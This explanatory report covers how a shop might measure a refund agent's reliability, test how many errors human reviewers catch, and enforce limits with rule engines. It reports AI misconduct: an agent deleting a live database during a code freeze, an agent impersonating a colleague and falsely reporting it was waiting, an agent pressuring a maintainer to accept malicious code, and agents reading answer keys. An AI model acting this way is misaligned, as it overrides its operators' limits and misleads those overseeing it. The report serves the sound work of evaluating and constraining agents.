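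An earlier version of this formula gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, explains the correction. The corrected scores run from 0.55 to 0.87, replacing the range of 30% to 75% that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave in *New Paper*, their blog post on the preprint.

Fault robustness compares accuracy with and without tool failures:

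fault robustness = accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, capped at 1

The metric is meant to be independent of how good the agent is to begin with, so an agent that drops from 80% to 76% scores 0.95, as does one that drops from 20% to 19%. The other two robustness metrics work the same way.

For predictability, the agent rates its own confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. Calibration sorts the tasks into bins by that rating and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of tasks the agent got right:

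calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in bin b and N is the total. Discrimination is the fraction of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. Guessing gives 0.5. An agent can do well on calibration but poorly on discrimination. If the erratic agent reports 90% confidence every time, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence can't be used to choose which refunds to check.

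For safety, a language model reads the log of each task and looks for broken rules, such as skipping an identity check or charging the wrong amount. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. Each task with one gets a weight w of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for its worst violation:

harm severity score = 1 − average w over the tasks with a violation

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity score)

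The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% could still have an excellent average.

The safety score has the same weakness. An agent that commits the worst kind of violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits the mildest kind in 4%. At the shop, the first agent would commit 100 severe violations a week.

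### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each agent did every task five times. It also did five rewordings of each task, and versions with tool faults or altered data formats. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where possible. Agents that run at higher temperatures may vary more.

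Their main finding is that reliability rose much less than accuracy over about two years of releases. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. On Princeton's dashboard, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% across the 15 agents, and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87.

The contrast is partly due to scale, since an agent that fails most tasks can still score 0.69 for reliability, which leaves it less room to improve. The shortfall from a perfect score drops from 0.31 for the worst score to 0.13 for the best in reliability, and from 83% to 20% in accuracy. Reliability still lags by this measure, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

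Consistency had little to do with quality. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for outcome consistency because it failed so consistently, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action across runs, but in a different order.

Most agents handled tool faults well, with 12 of the 15 scoring 0.95 or more, but the test was mild. It injected a fault into 20% of calls, but according to the published pseudocode, the test software then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. An error would therefore have reached the agent in only about 2% of calls. The faulty calls also never took effect, so repeating one was always safe. In a real shop, a refund call can time out after the money has been sent, and an agent that retries the call would then refund the customer twice.

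Rewording caused more trouble, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. Most of the leading models lost little on τ-bench, where an agent has few valid ways to proceed, but several dropped sharply on GAIA. A refund agent is closer to τ-bench. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, and they weren't always equivalent to the originals. One published example names France and Paris, which the original question left the agent to work out.

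Newer models were better calibrated, especially the Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse. The dashboard's discrimination scores range from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent, at 80%, scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. Even on τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave confidence ratings that helped somewhat in identifying likely failures. A company that wants to send doubtful cases to a person can't assume that the agent's stated confidence will identify them.

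Recent models broke fewer rules, and the best agent complied in 99% of tasks. The most common violation was a wrong amount, such as an incorrect charge or refund. This is partly reassuring for the refund agent, because code in the harness can check amounts.

### Longer tasks

Neither benchmark varies the length of a task systematically. Khanal and colleagues did so with 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, which would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. They ran ten open models three times per task with each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 runs, and proposed four metrics:

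- The reliability decay curve is meant to show how pass^k falls as tasks get longer, though the published curves plot the ordinary success rate.
- The graceful degradation score gives partial credit for each subtask completed.
- The variance amplification factor divides the variance of results on long tasks by the variance on short ones.
- The meltdown onset point is the step at which an agent's choice of tools becomes disorderly.

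The average success rate fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest. Partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Giving agents a notepad for their own observations never improved results on the longer tasks, and made them worse for six of the ten models.

Khanal and colleagues also conclude that success rates fall faster with task length than they would if errors were independent. Their figures support this only for the weaker models. They assume that a long task is equivalent to four short ones, so a 76% success rate on short tasks predicts about 34% on long ones, but the actual average was 50%. DeepSeek V3, one of their best models, succeeded on 85% of long tasks, compared with a predicted 74%.

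Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *APIFlow-Bench*, a test of 19 models on linked sequences of software calls. The models completed 74% of sequences with 20 subtasks, compared with the 41% predicted by multiplying their success rates on the separate subtasks. Part of the gap arises because the test grades only the last subtask and the earlier ones it depends on. The rest suggests that a model that understands a setting early tends to keep doing well in it. Both studies are reasons not to estimate a long task's success rate by multiplying those of its parts.

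Two of the four metrics are of little use to the shop. The variance amplification factor was highest for the strongest models. Khanal and colleagues call this a signature of capability, but it follows largely from the models' pass rates, because pass/fail results vary most when successes and failures are about equally common. DeepSeek V3 succeeded in 93% of its shorter tasks and 83% of its longer ones, and those two rates alone would give a factor of 2.2, close to the reported 2.5.

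The meltdown measure flags an agent that uses about four different tools within five calls. It would therefore flag a normal refund run that looks up the order, the delivery date, earlier refunds and the policy, but not an agent stuck repeating one call.

Partial credit is more helpful, as long as the shop uses it to find weak steps and not to excuse failures. In 77% of the failed 20-subtask runs that Wan and colleagues analysed, the agent changed the right records but then reported the result wrongly. Nearly all of these runs came from two of the simulated settings, so the percentage may differ elsewhere. In the shop, a similar failure would be a correct refund followed by a message with the wrong amount, which checking only the database would miss.

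### Errors in the test itself

A test can't demonstrate an error rate lower than that of its answer key. If the key is wrong for 2% of cases, a perfect agent will score 98%, and the shop will expect 200 errors a week that won't happen. To demonstrate 99.9% accuracy, a test needs a key with well under one wrong answer in 1,000.

Published benchmarks often contain many faulty tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. If correct work had been marked wrong on all 24, a perfect agent would have scored 52% on all 50.

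Accuracy was much higher on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set, and calibration was better too. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency didn't reliably improve, probably because a good agent fails a task with a wrong key every time, which counts as perfect consistency. A wrong key can therefore make a good agent look like the predictable one that always fails on gift cards.

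Errors in a test can also inflate an agent's score. In the GAIA tests, agents could open a file containing the correct answers, and many went straight to websites that had copied those answers. Princeton blocked access to both for the final version.

Wan and colleagues ran automated checks on every grader, but a reviewer still found six ways to make the finished system reject correct work or accept a wrong answer. They also found 18 task sequences, out of 226, that none of their 19 models ever passed. In each, the grader checked steps that the instructions didn't mention. A known solution did pass, so these tasks may just be very hard, but they are the right place to look for mistakes. A shop can likewise have someone re-check the expected answer to every request that its agent fails in all runs.

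### Objections

Rabanser and colleagues argue that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept that a model with 100% accuracy is also perfectly consistent, but argue that no current model is close to that level.

Some recent evidence suggests that better models are also more consistent, at least on some work. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, at diagnosing the causes of software faults. The share of cases solved at least once in three attempts was only two to seven percentage points higher with Sol, but the share solved in some attempts and not others fell from about a third with Luna to 7–8% with Sol.

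How much that matters depends on the accuracy a company needs. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think reliability would stop being a separate concern in high-stakes work only at three to five nines of accuracy (99.9% to 99.999%). The shop's two stricter targets are in that range. They also expect each further nine to be as hard to gain as the last, though this is a judgement rather than a result.

Consistency also isn't always desirable. A brainstorming assistant shouldn't give the same ideas every time, so Rabanser and colleagues let users drop or reweight any metric. The shop should want the agent to make the same decision on the same request, but has little reason to care whether it checks the delivery date or the policy first.

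Objections about the limited evidence are harder to answer. Two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the τ-bench score is based on 26 tasks, so a single task shifts it by almost four points. Agents were tested with only one harness per benchmark. The safety scores come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which judged agents built on models up to two years newer. The researchers acknowledge these problems and call their framework a starting point. Newer benchmarks have added evidence on repeated runs, but much less on confidence or safety.

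A company can still measure its own agent. Rabanser and colleagues chose indirect metrics partly because a general-purpose agent has no fixed range of tasks over which to define a failure rate. The shop's agent does have a fixed range, and the shop knows what kinds of request arrive and what the right result would be. It can count failures directly, and use code instead of a language model to judge most of them.

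### A minimum test for the refund agent

About 200 past requests are enough to find an agent's weak spots, though proving an error rate of one in 1,000 takes thousands. Repeating the same requests doesn't fill that gap, because five runs of one request share its difficulties. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) accordingly keeps variation between runs separate from differences between tasks. For the shop, a minimum test could look like this:

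1. Draw 200 closed requests at random and add at least 20 of each rare but important type, such as gift returns. Two employees work out the right result for each request separately and settle any disagreement before the test.
2. Run every request five times, each time on a fresh copy of the shop's systems. Code checks the amount, the account and the order record, and confirms that nothing else changed. An employee reads the messages to customers.
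3. Report the success rate and pass^5 for each type of request. List every request with mixed results, and recheck the answer key for those that failed all five times.
4. Have a model reword each customer's message five times, with typos and abbreviations. Run the agent on the new versions after an employee has confirmed that they contain the same facts.
5. Make each tool time out, return an error or cut off its data, and let these faults reach the agent. Include a refund call that pays the customer but never confirms it.
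6. Ask the agent for its confidence after every run, and calculate calibration and discrimination before relying on that figure to choose which cases a person sees.
7. Count the errors in each severity class separately.
8. Repeat the test whenever the model, the instructions or a tool changes, and add each new kind of mistake that turns up in live use.

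## Measuring what human approval catches

When a company stops requiring approval for its agent's actions, the only extra errors it lets through are the ones reviewers would have stopped. If reviewers stop few errors, the company loses little protection and saves their time. So before a shop lets its agent issue refunds without approval, it has to measure how many of the agent's errors its employees catch, as carefully as it measures how many the agent makes.

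### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

The catch rate is the share of the agent's errors that a reviewer stops. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct actions they stop. A company needs both figures, because a reviewer who rejected every refund would have a perfect catch rate.

If the agent errs at a rate e and the reviewer's catch rate is c, the rate of errors that get through is

e × (1 − c)

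Suppose the refund agent gets 1% of requests wrong, and an employee who checks every request catches 80% of the errors. Out of 100 wrong refunds a week, the employee stops 80 and 20 get through. That is 0.2% of requests, twice the shop's target of one in 1,000. To meet the target, the employee would have to catch 90% of the errors, or the agent would have to make half as many.

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the employee also stops 495 of the 9,900 correct refunds. Six of every seven refunds they stop are correct, and each of these delays a customer until someone looks at it again.

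If each wrong refund costs $40, stopping 80 a week saves the shop $3,200, but checking the week's 10,000 requests costs $10,000. The check pays for itself only if it also stops severe errors, so the shop needs a separate catch rate for each severity class.

### Planted errors and second reviews

The shop can't calculate a catch rate from its ordinary records, because they don't show the errors that everyone missed. It can estimate the rate by planting errors. The shop takes a closed request with a known right answer, changes the amount, the account or the reason for the refund, and puts it in the queue as if the agent had just proposed it. The harness blocks any payment if an employee approves it. If employees stop 160 of 200 planted errors, their catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 85%. With only 50 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval would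 be about 67% to 89%.

Airports already do this with the Threat Image Projection system, which many countries require for baggage screening. As Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the system adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag and notifies the screener immediately after a correct detection that the threat was artificial. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take extra training.

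The other way is to have two employees review the same sample separately. Suppose Ana and Ben each check the same 2,000 requests, and a supervisor confirms the errors they report. Ana finds 16, Ben finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. Ana caught 12 of the 15 errors Ben found, so her estimated catch rate is 80%. The estimated total is 16 × 15 / 12 = 20 errors, one more than the 19 they found between them. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking and releasing some fish and counting how many of them turn up in a later catch.

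Second reviews use real errors, but a sample this small gives only a rough estimate. Twelve out of 15 is compatible with a catch rate anywhere from 55% to 93%. The calculation also assumes that Ana and Ben miss errors independently. If the sample contained another 20 refunds based on doctored photographs that neither could recognise, the result would still be 80%, although Ana had caught only 16 of 40 errors.

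Severe errors are too rare to rely on finding one in 2,000 requests, so planting them is the only practical method. The false-alarm rate is easier to measure. A second employee re-examines a sample of the refunds the first employee stopped and counts how many were correct.

### What reviewers miss

In the most detailed recent experiment, reviewers caught far fewer than 80% of errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the supplied checks, and in two it passed them but contained a silent defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results, or 39%.

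Participants were also confident when they were wrong. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. So the shop can't find the errors its employees miss by asking them how sure they are.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the supplied checks, but in 23 they did something generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. One defect was that code totalling a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example might not have exposed it, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of those they missed what it meant.

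The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The tasks were also exercises, and one participant admitted trying less hard because the stakes felt low. But professionals report similar shortcuts in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), which is based on interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers work. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

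Part of the problem is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. In *Bias in the Loop*, a study of ways to reduce this bias, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Participants corrected 82% of typos and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the reporting rules.

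This is bad for the shop. Its code checks the amounts, so the errors left for employees to catch are mostly ones of policy and judgement, which people seem to miss most often.

Paying a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no real difference to the results. Participants who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms. People marked fewer figures as wrong when they had to supply the right one. The shop should therefore expect more approvals if rejecting a refund means filling in a form and approving it takes one click.

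### Approval fatigue

The best usage data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask for permission before most commands by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. It also describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the acceptance rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

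A high approval rate is consistent with both careful and careless review. A perfect reviewer of the refund agent would approve 99% of its refunds, and so might someone who hardly read them. To tell the two apart, Anthropic replaced one permission request per person with a clearly dangerous command in a coding exercise with 1,053 paid testers. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

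Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify replacing approvals with the automated check. The testers had none of their own code at risk, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They might have been more careful on a real project, or less careful if no one had been observing them. Even so, a catch rate this low for an obvious danger is a strong reason not to assume that reviewers catch 80% anywhere without measuring it.

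Many users stop answering approval requests altogether. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a press report by The Decoder on a February study by Anthropic, says new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study on the personal wiki jc-aiwiki, puts the share at over 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. It adds that users interrupt more often as they gain experience, going from 5% of turns to about 9%. Experienced users seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, though more interruptions don't necessarily mean they catch more errors.

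*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of problems with agents and files, of which 105 involved a weakness in user review. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the command would do. Some reports had both problems. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the script.

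Past approvals are therefore poor evidence of an agent's reliability. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If employees have approved 5,000 refunds in a row, the shop still doesn't know how many were right.

### Rare errors

People also miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. This makes a good agent harder to supervise than a bad one. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues,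 2026), a study of 60 people, concludes that drifting attention is the main cause.

Becker and colleagues list several remedies that failed, including forcing people to wait before answering. Results for having two people search are mixed, but planting targets helped. Students searched 250 displays of L shapes for a letter T, which appeared in a tenth of them. They found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that each contained a T and pointed it out after each answer. Further experiments suggested that planting worked by making targets seem more common. The benefit was largest for the kind of target planted most often, so an employee who regularly sees planted errors in the amount may get better at noticing wrong amounts but not wrong accounts.

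The size of the effect may be different for checking refunds than for looking for a letter, but most experiments on overseeing agents use far more errors than a company would see. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, two thirds of the tasks began with defective code, whereas only 1% of the shop's refunds are wrong. Attention may also fade quickly. Participants in the study fixed half of the silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence.

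An employee's catch rate therefore depends partly on how often the agent makes errors. Suppose the agent's error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. If the catch rate stays at 80%, two wrong refunds a week get through, but if it drops to 50% because errors have become so rare, five do. The shop has to measure the catch rate again whenever the agent improves.

The catch rate for severe errors is harder to measure. At the target rate, the whole team would see one about every ten weeks. Planting 20 a week would make them seem 200 times as common, and the measured catch rate would probably hold only while the planting continued.

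### Reasons to keep people involved

A measured catch rate can understate what people contribute, because the shop can plant only the kinds of errors it has thought of. An employee may notice that a dozen customers have sent the same photograph of a cracked kettle, even if nobody had listed that as a failure. *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) describes a more serious case from a security test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer stopped the change. The institute said that in several of the incidents only human vigilance had prevented success, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

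People also know things the agent doesn't, such as what a manager meant by an ambiguous policy or that a courier lost a lorry-load of parcels yesterday. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Some of the gap may be because plans are wrong more often, but it also fits the idea that people engage more when asked what they want done than when asked whether a command is safe.

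Responsibility is another reason for human approval. If the agent leaks a customer's address, someone has to answer to that customer, and an employee who approved the message can do so more credibly than someone who can only point to a log file. However, Dissanayake and colleagues argue that a person's final approval makes this responsibility meaningful only if that person understands the work well enough to judge it.

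Anthropic's automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude exceeded what the user had authorised, and even Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. These arguments support giving people time to think about some of the cases rather than having one person click through 10,000.

### Better approval requests

The information in an approval request affects how many errors people catch. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this with 80 volunteers who made 960 decisions, half of them on requests that should have been refused. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent then asked to send the auditor a report it had built from the raw invoices. The recipient and the tool were permitted, so nothing in the request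 looked wrong.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests caught | False alarms | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the overall effect stated and linked to the evidence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

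Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the relevant facts. Organising the facts better may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of about eight percentage points was uncertain enough that there may have been no effect.

If the same rates applied to the shop, moving from the short description to the linked evidence would stop about 31 more wrong refunds a week, but it would also stop nearly 600 more correct ones and increase reviewing time from about 45 hours to 92. The shop's actual rates would probably differ, since only 1% of its refunds are wrong.

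A useful approval request for a refund would show the amount beside the price paid, the account receiving the money beside the one that paid, and the customer's photograph beside the relevant policy clause. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing whether an action can be undone. The facts should come from the shop's own records, because an agent that has misread the order will describe it wrongly.

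Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model analyse 95 failed runs by groups of agents. In 72% of them, the log contained something that contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. An employee reviewing an agent's work needs to see such contradictions first, for example a delivery date that doesn't match the agent's reasoning.

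Fewer approval requests should also help, provided the ones people still see include most of the errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends reserving explicit approval for consequential actions and letting people review related actions together. The shop's employee would then judge a whole refund case once instead of approving ten steps. Shorter sessions are also worth trying, given how far the catch rate fell in Anthropic's test.

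Any new design needs its own test with planted errors, because reviewers may like a design that doesn't help them catch errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display of an agent's steps raised users' confidence, especially when they were wrong.

### Legal requirements in the EU

The EU will require human oversight for some uses, whatever its catch rate. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system. The article doesn't set a minimum catch rate or require a person to approve every action.

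An amendment that took effect in July postponed these rules. They now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the areas covered. An agent that only handles refunds probably falls outside these areas, but one that also decides which customers can buy on credit might not.

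## Defining a bounded operation and enforcing its limits

A person who approves refunds can miss mistakes. Code can stop some kinds of mistake every time, but only if the company first defines what the agent may do. In a bounded operation, the company specifies the permitted effects, preconditions and resource limits of an action or short workflow, and software outside the model enforces them. Refunds suit this approach because the shop's records already contain most of the facts the rules depend on.

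### A specification in four parts

In their study of failed agent runs, Wang and colleagues write a task specification as S = (G, I, A, B):

- G is the goal condition, which must be true when the run ends.
- I is the set of invariants, meaning conditions that must hold at every moment of the run.
- A is the set of authorised actions.
- B is the resource budget, such as a limit on steps, time or money.

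An agent completes the task if G holds at the end. Policy-compliant completion also requires that the agent took only actions in A and kept every invariant. For example, an agent that opens another customer's record to work out a refund, and issues the correct amount, completes the task but does not comply with policy. The specification can also allow safe termination, in which the agent stops or hands the case to a person without reaching the goal.

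One of the runs they examined shows what happens without such limits. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, and then start a server. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. A list of authorised actions that left out changes to user accounts would have blocked the renaming, and a limit on turns would have ended the wait, though neither would have helped the agent find the code.

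### The refund contract

For the refund agent, the specification could look like this:

| Part | Condition | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The customer has received a refund or a refusal, and a message that matches it | Code |
| Goal | The decision is the one the shop's policy calls for | Partly code, partly judgement |
| Invariant | The customer has passed an identity check | Code |
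| Invariant | The order belongs to that customer | Code |
| Invariant | The refund is at most the price paid and at most $100 | Code |
| Invariant | No order gets more than one refund | Code |
| Authorised actions | Read this customer's order, delivery date, earlier refunds, payment method and photograph; read the policy; calculate the amount; issue a refund; update the order; write to this customer | Code |
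| Budget | Ten actions | Code |

In the second row, code can compare the delivery date with the policy. The hard part is judging whether the customer's account of the damage is true, and the agent has to either do that itself or pass the case to an employee.

An engineer can write the other conditions precisely enough for a program to test them before each refund. For every refund call r, there must be an earlier order lookup k such that:

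k.order = r.order, k.customer = the verified customer, and r.amount ≤ min(k.paid, $100)

The values on the right have to come from the shop's systems, never from the model's text. If a customer writes that a manager has already approved $500, the model may treat the claim as true, but the price in the order record stays the same.

A limit of one refund per order can fail when two runs handle the same order at the same time. Each could look for an earlier refund, find none, and pay. To prevent this, the payment system has to check the order and reserve it in a single step. The limit also blocks some legitimate refunds. If a customer reported two broken mugs from the same order a week apart, an employee would have to handle the second refund.

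The budget is a similar compromise. A normal refund takes ten actions, so a limit of ten leaves no room to repeat a failed lookup or correct an early mistake. The shop could start with ten and raise the limit if too many runs end in a handover.

### Five places to enforce a limit

The prompt is the weakest place to set a limit. An instruction makes a forbidden action less likely but can't rule it out, because the model that reads the instruction also selects the action. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent to do nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing an automatic separation between development and live databases, which doesn't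 depend on the agent following instructions.

Such lapses are common. *VIGIL* (2026) reports that an agent using a published set of Microsoft instructions overwrote an existing file despite the rule "never overwrite". In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), an airline-service agent running on a small open model had its policy in the prompt, but 66% of the changes it tried to make in the booking system broke that policy, or 37% on a more lenient reading of the rule about customer confirmation. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports at least one violation in 18% of airline tasks even with the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6.

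A narrow tool interface, like the wrappers used by some teams in Pan and colleagues' study, is stronger because it removes options altogether. The refund tool has no field for an account and looks up the original payment card itself. Similarly, the model can pick a message template and let the message tool fill in the amount from the payment record, so the agent can't refund $40 and then tell the customer to expect $50.

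Credentials limit what the agent can reach even when a tool is faulty. The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the access its current task requires. For each run, the harness can request a temporary key that opens only the verified customer's records. This protects other customers' addresses better than a filter on outgoing messages, since the model can't repeat an address it never received.

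A rule engine is a program that checks each tool call before it runs. It can enforce conditions that depend on several facts, such as the amount requested, the price paid and any earlier refund. The strongest option adds a machine-checked proof, in which another program shows mathematically that the rule engine or the agent's plan meets its written conditions for every possible input, whereas tests can cover only a sample.

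This order is only a rough guide. Withholding a tool from the agent is safer than restricting it with a faulty rule, and a proof about a plan gives little assurance if the agent can depart from the plan. In practice, the shop would use several of these methods together.

### Checking each call before it runs

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents an early rule engine for agents. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In one example, the trigger is a money transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the response is to ask the user. The engine can also stop the run, take a fixed action instead, or have the model reconsider. For the shop, the trigger would be a refund call, the check would be whether the amount is above $100, and the response would be to hand over to an employee.

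The researchers tested the engine on a simulated household robot, among other agents. Without the engine, the robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category. The engine reduced this to zero in all ten categories, but also lowered the robot's success on safe tasks from 59% to 54%. Each check took one to three milliseconds. However, the researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so hazards that nobody had described would be harder to stop. When a model wrote the rules instead, one rule banned pouring any liquid, which would also stop the robot from watering a plant.

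Fixed rules suit an agent that does one job. A general assistant needs different permissions for each task, and Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, generate them automatically:

1. A model reads the user's request and lists the tools and arguments that the task needs. The engine blocks everything else.
2. The engine checks every tool call against this list.
3. After a tool returns new information, the model may propose a revised list.
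4. A solver, a program that can settle logical questions of this kind, determines whether the revised list would allow any call that the old one didn't. If not, the revision takes effect at once. If so, it needs approval.

Because of the last step, the agent's permissions can only shrink unless someone agrees to extend them. The main purpose is to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, Progent cut the share that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on ordinary tasks, even though it was set to approve every extension automatically. When a person reviewed the permissions, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the revisions needed approval.

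Progent did less well in a later test by Yu and colleagues, who were comparing it with their own system. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, with a small open model, Progent cut successful attacks from 46.5% to 5.6%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79% to 63%. Most of the remaining successful attacks involved requests such as paying a bill "like last month". Because the user hadn't named an account, permissions based on the request couldn't restrict where the money went.

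A bigger problem for the refund agent is that Progent assumes the user is honest, but the shop's user is a customer who may not be. The shop should therefore base the agent's permissions on its own policy and the order record, and treat the customer's message as an unverified claim.

CaMeL, another system from 2025, goes further than Progent. It plans the steps from the user's request alone, so text the agent reads later can't change them. It also tracks where each piece of data came from. Shi and colleagues point out that it requires changing the agent's internal design. According to Yu and colleagues, task success fell by 3 to 32 percentage points in CaMeL's main evaluation, depending on the model.

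Companies can also buy a rule engine, such as the one Amazon's cloud business, AWS, released in March (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools compares each request with policies written in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. Once a company attaches policies to the gateway, the gateway blocks every request they don't allow. In June AWS added filters for harmful content and sensitive information, with charges based on the number of policy checks (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). A good test for any such system, from AWS's security blog, is that the policies must be easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour.

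### Turning a written policy into rules

AWS's service can convert plain English into Cedar, but Yu and colleagues show why someone has to check the result of any such conversion. Their system, NOMOS, has a model turn each clause of a policy into candidate rules five times, using a fixed list of conditions, and keeps the rules that appear in most of the attempts. A program then looks for rules that can't work as written. It had to repair or reject 37% of the candidates for an airline policy and 13% of those for a retail policy.

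One clause required the agent to authenticate the customer before any other action. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past the first step. Another rule would have required the customer's confirmation just to look up a flight.

Checking a rule's structure won't catch every mistake. A telecoms policy required staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the resulting rule blocked payment requests whenever a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations, where the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in cases that the agent had handled successfully. The shop can likewise test each rule on its closed refund requests before switching it on.

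They then tested the finished rules on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and counted violations with a separate, hand-written set of rules. The share of changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tasks. Each decision took microseconds.

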